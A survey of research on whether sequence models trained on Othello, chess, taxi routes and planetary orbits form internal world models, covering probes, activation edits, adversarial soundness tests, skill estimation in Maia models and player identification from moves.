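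Li and colleagues concluded from the poor results with linear probes that the internal board had no simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model does represent the board linearly, but labels discs by whether they belong to the player about to move. The earlier probes did poorly because they were trained to detect a different property.

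| Method | Best accuracy, in per cent |
|---|---|
| Guess the most common state of each square at that point in the game | 61.8 |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0 |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7 |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6 |

This code suits the task because a legal move for either player traps "yours" between a new disc and "mine". In the example above, D5 is white after both the second and third moves. It counts as "yours" after the second, when Black plays next, and as "mine" after the third, when White plays next.

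A probe for colour has to undo this switching. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. A weighted sum cannot express this either-or condition, but a two-layer network can, which explains why only the non-linear probes found the colours.

The linear code also made editing easier. For each square, the probe supplies a direction in the activations for "mine", "yours" and "empty", and Nanda and colleagues simply added a multiple of one of these directions:

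x′ = x + αv

Here x is the original activations, v is the chosen direction and α is the strength of the edit. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about as many as the earlier method did. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an edit.

The internal board explained less of the model's predictions late in the game. If the model always computed the board before the legal moves, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves, but from about move 30 onwards the order was often reversed. Most squares are full by then and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the internal board still worked in late positions, however, with an average of 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the model probably combines several methods.

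### Many small rules instead of one algorithm

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a 2024 research training programme, argues that the network computes the board using a large collection of rules about small parts of it. The alternative is that it learned a compact procedure, like the few lines of code a programmer would write to flip discs.

The report's example is a rule about row 4. If a player has placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is a reasonable guess because a disc on the edge of the board often captures the discs beside it, but later layers have to correct it when it is wrong.

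The researchers found similar specialisation in individual neurons, the units that make up each layer. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that make a particular move legal. For 75.2 per cent of them, the researchers found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that almost perfectly detected the pattern or a small group of patterns containing it. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which is useful because some moves, such as corners, are never legal in the first few turns.

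The researchers could not rule out a compact algorithm operating alongside these rules. Readers who commented on the report questioned the contrast between such an algorithm and the rules. A Transformer processes all squares at once, so even an exact algorithm would look like many local checks when spread across its neurons. Othello-GPT also has only eight layers for up to 60 moves, too few to update the board one move at a time. Approximate rules, corrected layer by layer, may be close to the best such a network can do. The analysis is evidence against Othello-GPT containing a neat simulator of the game, but the edits still show that it builds and uses a representation of the board.

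### Seven other language models

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral, because one network could be a special case. With the full synthetic dataset, all seven had error rates below 0.1 per cent. Their error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when they had to produce two moves in a row.

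Pre-training on language helped little and often hurt. With 20,000 synthetic games, six of the seven models did worse when pre-trained on text. GPT-2's error rate, for instance, was 32.4 per cent with pre-training and 26.8 per cent without it. With the full dataset, the difference disappeared.

Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's, and the mapped activations had similarity scores between 69 and 97 per cent. They consider this stronger evidence of a world model than probes provide. That claim seems too strong, because the models could resemble one another without representing the board correctly. The compared models were also trained on only 20,000 games, and on synthetic games they still chose illegal moves at least 23 per cent of the time. The low error rates in all seven models are more convincing evidence.

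### A chess model trained on human games

Most of the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board internally comes from the version trained on random games. Few real datasets resemble random games, and similar methods had given poor results on the version trained on championship games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship dataset was too small, so he trained chess models on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many games as the championship dataset contained.

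His models read games as plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predict the next character. The larger one, with 50 million parameters and 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. The smaller one, with 25 million parameters and 8 layers, reached 99.6 per cent. None of 100 sampled games played by the model matched a training game beyond the tenth turn.

Karvonen trained linear probes to identify the contents of each square from 13 possibilities (empty, or one of six kinds of piece on either side). The best probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 74.7 per cent for a probe on an untrained network of the same size. Empty squares are easy to guess, which raises both figures. But an error rate of 0.4 per cent is about one wrong square in every four positions, so the best probe must have identified nearly all the pieces correctly too. Another probe could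 estimate the players' skill.

He then deleted pieces from the model's internal board. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square, leaving the text of the game unchanged. The edit raised the share of the larger model's moves that would be legal on a board without the piece from 40.5 to 92 per cent. The share was low before the edit mostly because the model moved that piece.

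The edit also lowered the share of moves that were legal on the original board from 99.9 to 85.4 per cent, partly because the model now moved other pieces onto the square it treated as empty. One would expect this if the model uses its internal board to choose moves for all its pieces, but not if the edit only discouraged moves from that one square. The method was imprecise, though, and in one example it also blurred the positions of other pawns on the internal board.

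### Why legal moves can hide a poor world model

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the columns are 1,000 squares high, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

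Two different positions may allow the same next move, and their legal moves may differ only many moves later, so Vafa and colleagues tested longer continuations in two ways.

- Compression: if two sequences lead to the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both. In chess, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and 1.Nf3 e5 2.e4 are such a pair.
- Distinction: if two sequences lead to different positions, the model should allow the continuations that are legal in one but not in the other.

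A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every step at least a minimum probability. This minimum was 1 per cent in the main experiment, which used Manhattan taxi routes written as turn-by-turn directions. In the table, 1.00 is a perfect score.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe for current location | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
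| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The models scored very well on the usual measures and much worse on the new ones. The failures also mattered in practice. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 6 per cent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 93 per cent of the time when they replaced half of the turns.

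Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT. The synthetic version, trained on random games, did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours. The championship version failed to match most pairs of openings that led to the same board, and failed as soon as the researchers forced detours. Othello-GPT's best-known result therefore holds under a stricter test only for the synthetic version.

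The championship version may have scored low partly because it was trained to imitate strong players, who avoid bad moves. It therefore gives legal but bad moves a low probability, and the tests can count these as moves the model does not allow. But this doesn't explain why it made illegal moves after a detour.

### Adversarial games and soundness

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used a test that avoids this ambiguity. They asked whether chess models are sound. Let s be a legal sequence of moves, W(s) the set of legal next moves, and m(s) the move that the model chooses. The model is sound if

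m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s after which a legal move exists.

A model is sound if it never makes an illegal move. It doesn't have to consider every legal move, so a model that plays only good moves can be sound. A single illegal move proves that a model is unsound. To find such moves, Balogh and Jelasity wrote an adversary that plays White against the model.

1. Start from a ten-move sequence taken from the model's training data.
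2. For each legal White move, run the model and find the illegal reply to which it gives the highest probability.
3. Play the White move for which that probability is greatest.
4. Let the model reply with its most likely move. The adversary wins if the reply is illegal or if the model wrongly predicts that the game is over.
5. Otherwise, repeat from step 2.

They tested 24 models with 86 million parameters each, trained on six datasets with four training methods, and none was sound. The table shows the results for ordinary next-token training as percentages. The last two columns give the share of 1,000 games in which the model broke the rules.

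| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Against random legal moves | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3 | 95.4 | 99.6 |
| 2 million random | 99.1 | 85.4 | 99.9 |
| 10 million random | 99.9 | 67.3 | 97.2 |
| 16 million human | 99.9 | 10.7 | about 39 |
| 16 million human, starting after 60 random moves | – | 49.5 | 86.4 |

The model trained on human games appears much sounder than the others, except when the game starts from an unfamiliar position. Balogh and Jelasity think it normally steers games back towards positions like those in its training data, where it rarely makes mistakes.

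The adversary forced the model trained on 10 million random games to make an illegal move in 44.5 per cent of games and to predict falsely that the game was over in 50.2 per cent. Many of the models also became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. False endings and failures in overlong games both violate the definition of soundness, but they are weaker evidence than illegal moves of whether a model can follow the pieces. Most of the other models failed mainly by making illegal moves. A further 24 models based on the Llama architecture gave similar results.

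Balogh and Jelasity also questioned whether the models use the boards that probes find. They tried an adversary that chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. It confused the probe but was weak at forcing the models into illegal moves. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded 54.1 per cent of the time, less often than random moves did. When it forced the model trained on human games into an illegal move, that move was legal on the probe's board in only 19 per cent of cases. In the rest, the model made a move that the probe's board correctly showed to be illegal.

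Training models to predict the board along with the next move produced nearly perfect probes when the dataset was large, but it hardly made the models sounder. From these results, Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the board that the probes decode has no causal role in most of the models.

### Unfamiliar positions and chess variants

A chess model can make an illegal move because it has lost track of the pieces or because it has misapplied the rules. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested only the ability to apply the rules. Their 270-million-parameter model receives the current board as input, so it doesn't need to track moves. It learned to predict the move preferred by Stockfish, the leading chess engine.

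They removed certain kinds of position from the training data, such as boards with three white queens, and used these and other unusual boards as tests.

| Test | Legal moves, in per cent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100 |
| More pieces of one kind than at the start | 97.2 |
| Two bishops on squares of the same colour | 97.6 |
| Shuffled starting positions from the variant Chess960 | 96.5 |
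| Boards with up to 15 white knights and 4 rooks | 90.2 |
| Full games of Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king | 96.0 |

The model's only errors on unfamiliar puzzles were four illegal moves with pinned pieces, which cannot move without exposing the king to capture. It moved legally in the other 338 puzzles that contained a pin. Mészáros and colleagues take the results as evidence that the model learned rules it can recombine in new situations. Their tests did not search for the model's weak points, so an adversary might have found many more errors. Playing well was harder for the model than playing legally, and its Lichess rating for the chess variant Horde was higher than that of only 8.4 per cent of players.

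Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, tested the tracking of pieces separately. They trained four kinds of network on 10 million human games to output the whole position after every move. A position counted as wrong if even one move counter was wrong. The largest networks, with about 40 million parameters, gave exactly the right position at least 99.95 per cent of the time in new human games, and between 96.6 and 99.0 per cent of the time in random games of the same length. When random games ran to their natural, greater length, even the best network was right only about 80 per cent of the time. Even networks trained directly to track the board do so less reliably when the play is unfamiliar, which may explain some of the failures against the adversary.

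### Which claims survive

Networks trained only on moves can form an internal representation of the board. Whether they use it to choose moves is more disputed, and the answer depends partly on which layers researchers examine. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, just before activations are turned into move probabilities, when the network may already have finished using it. Karvonen's probes worked best in earlier layers, and the Othello edits by Li and colleagues began halfway through the network. Those edits changed the models' moves as predicted, so they are better evidence about cause than a comparison between a probe and the model's output.

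These models have learned the rules of the game only approximately. The approximation is most accurate for positions like those in the training data, and random games cover more of the possible positions than expert games do. The version of Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games comes closest, but it still makes an illegal move about once in every 10,000 predictions, so it does not meet the strict definition of soundness either.

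## Chess models that infer how strong a player is

A human player's strength affects nearly every move they make, but the list of moves does not include it. A model that predicts human moves could therefore benefit from estimating it. Chess sites measure strength with Elo ratings or close variants, computed from results against other rated players. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75 per cent against them.

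Some chess models have learned to estimate skill without access to ratings. Others receive ratings as input, and a few are built to identify players, so their results are much weaker evidence of unexpected learning.

### Why skill helps to predict a move

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows a position in which a player's queen can capture a rook, but the opponent then takes the queen. A better move wins only a pawn, but it gives check and keeps the queen safe. A novice may well take the rook, while an expert will almost always notice the danger.

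As an invented example, suppose that half of the players in this position are novices, who take the rook 60 per cent of the time, and half are experts, who take it 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise, both groups take the pawn. If a model has no information about the player, its best prediction is a 32.5 per cent chance that the player takes the rook. If the earlier moves make it 90 per cent likely that the player is a novice, the best prediction rises to 54.5 per cent.

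Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the move the player chose. In this position, the average penalty is 0.63 for a model that ignores the player's skill and 0.44 for one with exact information about it. A model can get part of this improvement by estimating skill from the player's earlier blunders and good moves.

Real games show the same effect. Maia, released in 2020, is a set of nine networks that predict human moves, each trained on players of a different rating. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) compared these networks on the same test games. The network trained on players rated about 1100 predicted 51.5 per cent of moves by players rated up to 1600, but only 45.9 per cent of moves by players above 2000. The network trained on players rated about 1900 predicted 48.5 and 53.2 per cent respectively.

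### A skill estimate that nobody asked for

Karvonen tested whether the two chess models whose internal boards he had probed also represented players' skill. The models were trained only on moves, and he used players' ratings only to train the probes. He probed activations between turns 25 and 35 because skill is hard to judge early in a game. Even a classifier built to estimate skill, described in *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), assigned players to the correct skill group out of seven at most 31.7 per cent of the time after 16 half-moves (eight moves by each side).

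His first probe was trained to predict White's exact rating, and it was off by 150 points on average. A probe on an untrained network was off by only 215 points. Most of the games came from players rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range is rarely far off.

Karvonen then gave the probe the easier task of telling players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the larger model and 88.6 per cent on the smaller one, compared with 69.3 and 70.2 per cent on untrained networks of the same sizes. These gaps of about 20 points are good evidence that the models learned something about skill. But the test left out players rated in between, who make up most of the dataset, and the weak regression result suggests that the models distinguish those players much less well.

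The skill probe worked best at the last layer, and the board probe worked best at layer 12 of 16. Karvonen suggests that the model works out the board and candidate moves while separately estimating skill, and that the skill estimate then affects which move it selects. The probes alone cannot confirm this.

### Raising and lowering the playing strength

To test whether the estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. The difference between the two averages is a skill vector:

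v = (average activations, strong players) − (average activations, weak players)

He added a multiple of v to the activations to strengthen the model's play and subtracted that multiple to weaken it. In each condition, the model played 5,000 games against Stockfish at its lowest level, about 1300 Elo. The table shows the model's score as a percentage, counting a draw as half a win.

| Model and starting position | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
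|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The lower scores are weaker evidence than the higher ones, because almost any disturbance to a network will make it play worse. But Karvonen kept the edits small enough that more than 98 per cent of moves remained legal, so the model was not just producing nonsense.

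However, a random disturbance is very unlikely to make a model play better, and the larger model scored 2.6 times as much after a random opening with the vector added. Random moves look like those of a very weak player, and the skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Karvonen's explanation is that the model continued these games as a weak player would, and the vector restored some of the ability it already had. A vector taken from the probe worked almost as well in the larger model, raising its score to 42.2 per cent. This links the information the probe detects to the model's choice of moves.

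From the normal starting position, the vector helped much less. The training games had an average rating of 1690, which Karvonen thinks was already above what the models could manage, so there was little unused ability to bring out.

### The Maia models receive the rating as an input

Maia-2 replaces the nine networks with a single one. It takes as input the current position and each player's rating band, which is one of 11. It does not have to infer skill, and its designers trained it to play differently at different ratings.

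Tang and colleagues wanted the predictions to change smoothly with rating, as people's play does when they improve. In 27 per cent of test positions, Maia-2's probability for the correct move rose at every step up in rating, compared with 1 per cent for the original Maia networks. Changing the player's rating altered the predicted move in up to 22 per cent of positions, compared with at most 6 per cent for changing the opponent's.

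The newest version, Maia-3, predicts 57.1 per cent of human moves on a standard test, compared with 52.0 per cent for Maia-2. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found in *Chessformer* that it predicts substantially better when it receives the seven previous positions in addition to the current one and both players' ratings. They suggest that earlier moves reveal players' plans and weaknesses. If so, a rating leaves out some information about the player that is present in their moves.

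### What a model can know while playing badly

Because Maia-2 can play at any level with the same weights, researchers can study what happens inside it when it plays badly. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) tested whether the weak setting removes information about the position or leaves it there with less effect on the move.

The researchers collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, finds the best move at high ratings, and switches from one to the other only once as the rating rises. A blunder here is a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They then trained linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once.

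The probes averaged about 96 per cent accuracy, and this barely changed with the rating. For a typical concept, the standard deviation in accuracy across the 11 rating settings was 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93 per cent accurate at the lowest, so the model represents the concepts in nearly the same way at both.

Maia-2's design makes this stability less surprising. The first part of the network processes the board without the ratings, which enter only in the two Transformer blocks that follow. Simple facts about the board can pass through those blocks largely unchanged. Most of the concepts are also simple. Of the 172, 128 record whether the piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders.

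Tang and colleagues had already found that their probes recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position more accurately at higher rating settings, but recovered simpler facts, such as whether a player still had both bishops, equally well at every setting. At low settings, the model therefore seems to keep the basic facts but lose some information about who is winning. Jiao and colleagues did not test concepts that require planning several moves ahead.

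They next tested whether the information left at weak settings was enough for strong play. They froze the whole network except its output layer, which turns the final activations into move scores and contains 8.2 per cent of the parameters. For each of 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they trained a new output layer to choose the best move. The table shows how often the model found that move in positions it had not trained on.

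| Rating given to Maia-2 | Original model, per cent | New output layers, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 91.2 |

An output layer can only combine what is already in the activations, so the activations at the lowest setting must have contained most of what the model needed. The lowest band still reached 80.0 per cent when Jiao and colleagues trained the new layers only on activations from the highest setting, so the layers did not need training on the weak settings to play better.

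The figures do not mean that Maia-2 has a hidden ability to play at an 83 per cent level. The original score of 14.4 per cent is low partly because the researchers selected positions where the weakest setting blunders. Each new layer also had an easier task than a chess player, because the best move in all its training positions dealt with the same concept. A layer trained on threats to one square could learn to favour moves that answer such threats. On positions about other concepts, the layers did worse than the original model at all but the lowest ratings.

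Jiao and colleagues also tried a second method that did not retrain the output layer. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, and amplified the features most closely associated with each concept. Accuracy in the lowest band rose to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent when they amplified random features.

The rating also changes how a model computes its moves. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each attention head of a Maia-3 model in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured the effect on the score of a chosen move. At higher ratings, the heads with the most effect were in deeper layers. The shift was largest, at 0.88 layers, for knight forks that attack the king and queen, but it also occurred for blunders. Maia-3 receives the ratings together with the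 board at the start, so these results may not carry over to Maia-2. They fit the idea that a higher rating changes how the network uses information about the board.

Weak play is poor evidence of missing knowledge. Maia-2's moves at the lowest setting alone might suggest that it cannot detect a threatened piece, even though a probe could identify the threat from its activations. Karvonen's random openings led to a similar underestimate without any rating in the input. Jiao and colleagues recommend testing a model under several conditions and checking whether limited changes bring out better performance. They do not claim that language models work the same way, or that a weak answer means a model is hiding its ability.

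### Playing better than the players in the training data

Zhang and colleagues use the term "transcendence" for a model outperforming every source it learned from. They tested for this in chess by training 50-million-parameter models to imitate play in Lichess games in which no player was rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw moves and results but no ratings. Those limited to players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, but the one with the 1500 limit did not exceed it.

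The models exceeded their limits only at low temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how moves are chosen from the model's probabilities. At temperature τ, each probability p becomes p^(1/τ), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while one near zero makes the model play its most likely move almost every time.

This happens because a low temperature works like a vote. If two players each find the best move, B, 40 per cent of the time but tend to make different mistakes, a model that imitates both learns the average of their habits.

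| Move | Player 1 | Player 2 | Model, τ = 1 | Model, τ = 0.5 | Model, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | 50% | 10% | 30% | 26.5% | 5% |
| B (best) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 47% | 90% |
| C (bad) | 10% | 50% | 30% | 26.5% | 5% |

At a temperature of 1, the model is no better than the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds in general if every player is equally likely to supply each example, because the model's expected score is then the average of the players' scores and cannot exceed the best one. At low temperature, the model chooses the move that both players often find over either of the two mistakes.

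The method fails if the players share a mistake. If Player 2 had the same habits as Player 1, the average would be 50 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. A model at a very low temperature would then nearly always play A and do worse than either player.

Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why the model limited to 1500 failed. They measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games. Variety was highest in the games limited to 1000 and lowest in those limited to 1500. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in this way.

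Three models are not much evidence for this explanation, and their measure covers little of the middlegame, where most positions are unique. Alternatively, a rating of about 1500 may be the most that a network of this size can reach when it must follow the game from the moves alone. Karvonen's larger model had the same number of parameters, and he judged it weaker than the 1690 average of its training games. Training a larger network on the same games could help distinguish the two explanations.

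In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the variety of sources directly by training GPT-2 on texts by simulated experts. Each expert knew only some of the facts about a fictional world and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. Real people often share misconceptions, which voting cannot correct. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do better than its sources if experts write mostly about what they know, because correct answers then outnumber errors on each topic.

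Nobody trained the chess models to play better than the players in their data, so this result is emergent, although it appears only at a low sampling temperature. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find ideas no human expert could.

### Recognising individual players

If moves reveal a player's strength, they may also reveal who the player is. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a separate Maia network on the games of each of 400 players. They trained each network only to predict its player's next move, and it did so 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best original Maia.

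The researchers then took 100 games by one of the players and ran all 400 networks on them, though the networks had been trained to predict moves, not to identify players. The network that predicted the most moves correctly belonged to the right player 98 per cent of the time, compared with 0.25 per cent for a random guess.

A small advantage per move is enough because it adds up. Suppose a player makes 4,000 moves in 100 games, and the right network predicts 55 per cent of them correctly while the others predict 50 per cent. The right network will predict about 200 more moves than each of the others. If the predictions are independent, chance typically shifts each total by only about 32.

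Players are easier to recognise because they often repeat memorised openings. Without the first 30 half-moves, accuracy fell to 55 per cent with 100 games and to 11 per cent with ten. Mistakes were at least as revealing as good moves, with accuracy of 98.9 per cent when the researchers used only blunders from anywhere in the game. The networks had therefore learned personal habits that a single rating does not describe.

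A system trained specifically to identify players does much better later in the game. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues trained a network to give similar numerical descriptions to games by the same person and different ones to games by different people. Without the first 15 moves by each side, it identified the right player 95 per cent of the time among the same 400 players. Among 2,844 candidates, it was right 86 per cent of the time without those moves and 98 per cent with them. It could also identify people whose games were not in its training data if it had 100 of their games for comparison.

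Skill differences do not explain this result, because the network was still right 92.6 per cent of the time when all the candidates were rated close to 1900. It did much worse on top players, identifying 31 per cent of them from 2,157 candidates. The network had trained only on amateurs, so its low score may reflect unfamiliar play more than a lack of personal style. In a survey in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 80 per cent of respondents agreed that professionals can be recognised from their moves.

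The researchers warn that such a system could link a player's anonymous account to their main one. Changing openings offers some protection. When the researchers split one player's games as White by whether the first move was e4 or d4, the network's descriptions of the two groups differed, on average, as much as its descriptions of two different people.

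## A model that predicted planetary orbits without learning gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly, but they found little sign that it had learned gravity, even though gravity determines every position that a planet passes through. In contrast, some chess models learned to track the board and estimate the players' skill, both of which help them predict moves.

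Their experiment follows an episode in the history of science. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses with the sun at one focus. This let astronomers predict the paths accurately but did not explain them. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force that also applies far beyond planets:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The force on the planet points towards the sun.

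### Simulated solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the sun's mass, and the orbits varied in size and elongation. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's.

The researchers represented each system as a sequence that listed the position of every body at one moment, then at the next, and so on. The time step was a week in half of the sequences and six months in the rest, and a token at the start of each sequence indicated which. To turn positions into tokens, the researchers divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide.

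A Transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position from 20 billion of these tokens. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

### From positions to forces

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. They used the eight planets of our solar system, supplied the correct force at 1 per cent of the points, and had the model predict the rest. They rescaled the forces in each orbit to a maximum of 1, so the model did not need any masses. It only had to output forces that pointed at the sun and weakened with the square of the distance.

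The model predicted the force vectors poorly. A simple comparison program was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and it predicted the forces well using the two most similar labelled points.

In a larger test, the model predicted the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. For one sample of systems, the search returned:

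F ∝ [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂)

For another sample, the search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. It returned a different wrong formula for each of the five samples. The search found Newton's law every time when it used the comparison program's predictions instead.

The formulas show that the predictions do not follow Newton's law. They are weaker evidence that the model uses its own strange laws, because symbolic regression will return some formula even for predictions that are mostly noise. The task was also hard because a planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the model could not work out the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by adding two labelled points from every test system to the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect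 the motion, and symbolic regression again returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

Three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did badly on most of a small version of the test. They received an orbit with ten force values and had to fill in the rest, without being told that the numbers were forces. Their training text must have included Newton's law many times, so a model can fail this kind of test even if it has learned the law.

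### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test. Many patterns can fit a small dataset, and a learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of them rather than others. If a model learned a particular world model in pre-training, the patterns it tends to learn should depend on the state of that world. For a world with a limited number of states, the test works as follows.

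1. Choose a state that the model may have learned to track, such as the arrangement of discs on an Othello board.
2. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and make a dataset of 100 inputs with their labels.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the pre-trained model on this dataset.
4. Record the copy's predictions for a fixed set of other inputs.
5. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
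6. Take pairs of inputs and count how often a copy gives both the same prediction.

This produces two scores:

R-IB = share of matching predictions for inputs in the same state

D-IB = 1 − share of matching predictions for inputs in different states

The R stands for respecting state and the D for distinguishing it. Suppose inputs A and B lead to state 1, and C and D lead to state 2. Four datasets cover every way of labelling the two states. The table shows what three imaginary models predict for A, B, C and D, in that order.

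| Labels of states 1 and 2 | Ideal model | Model that splits states | Model that merges states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| R-IB | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| D-IB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Each row has two same-state comparisons, A with B and C with D, for a total of eight. The ideal model gives matching answers in all eight and the splitting model in four. Of the 16 comparisons between different states, the ideal model gives matching answers in eight, because two states receive the same random label half the time. The merging model gives matching answers in all 16. Its perfect R-IB is not useful evidence on its own, since a model that gives every input the same answer would also get it. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect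 and 0 is uninformative.

For planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously. The researchers therefore used labels that were simple functions of these quantities and compared the model with a program that had access to the quantities themselves. The fine-tuned copies of the model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

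### Othello and a walk along a line

Keyon Vafa and colleagues applied the same probe to Othello and to a much simpler world, a line of up to five positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares the line to a row of lily pads, with a frog calling out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. Models trained on the calls always chose a legal next move. Their probe scores were high when the line was short and fell as it grew. With five positions, the Transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, while an LSTM, an older design that reads sequences one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

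In Othello, the Transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. The table compares three pre-trained networks with networks of the same design that started from random weights. The last column gives accuracy on the separate task of reporting which colour has more discs on the board.

| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Disc-majority task, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random start | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4 |
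| Transformer, pre-trained | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6 |
| Mamba-2, random start | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82.1 |
| Mamba-2, pre-trained | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97.0 |
| LSTM, random start | 0.44 | 0.68 | 78.6 |
| LSTM, pre-trained | 0.56 | 0.61 | 90.1 |

Pre-training made all three networks worse at telling boards apart on the probe. The researchers suspected that the models grouped boards by their legal next moves. For the Transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. All five designs they tested showed this gap. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

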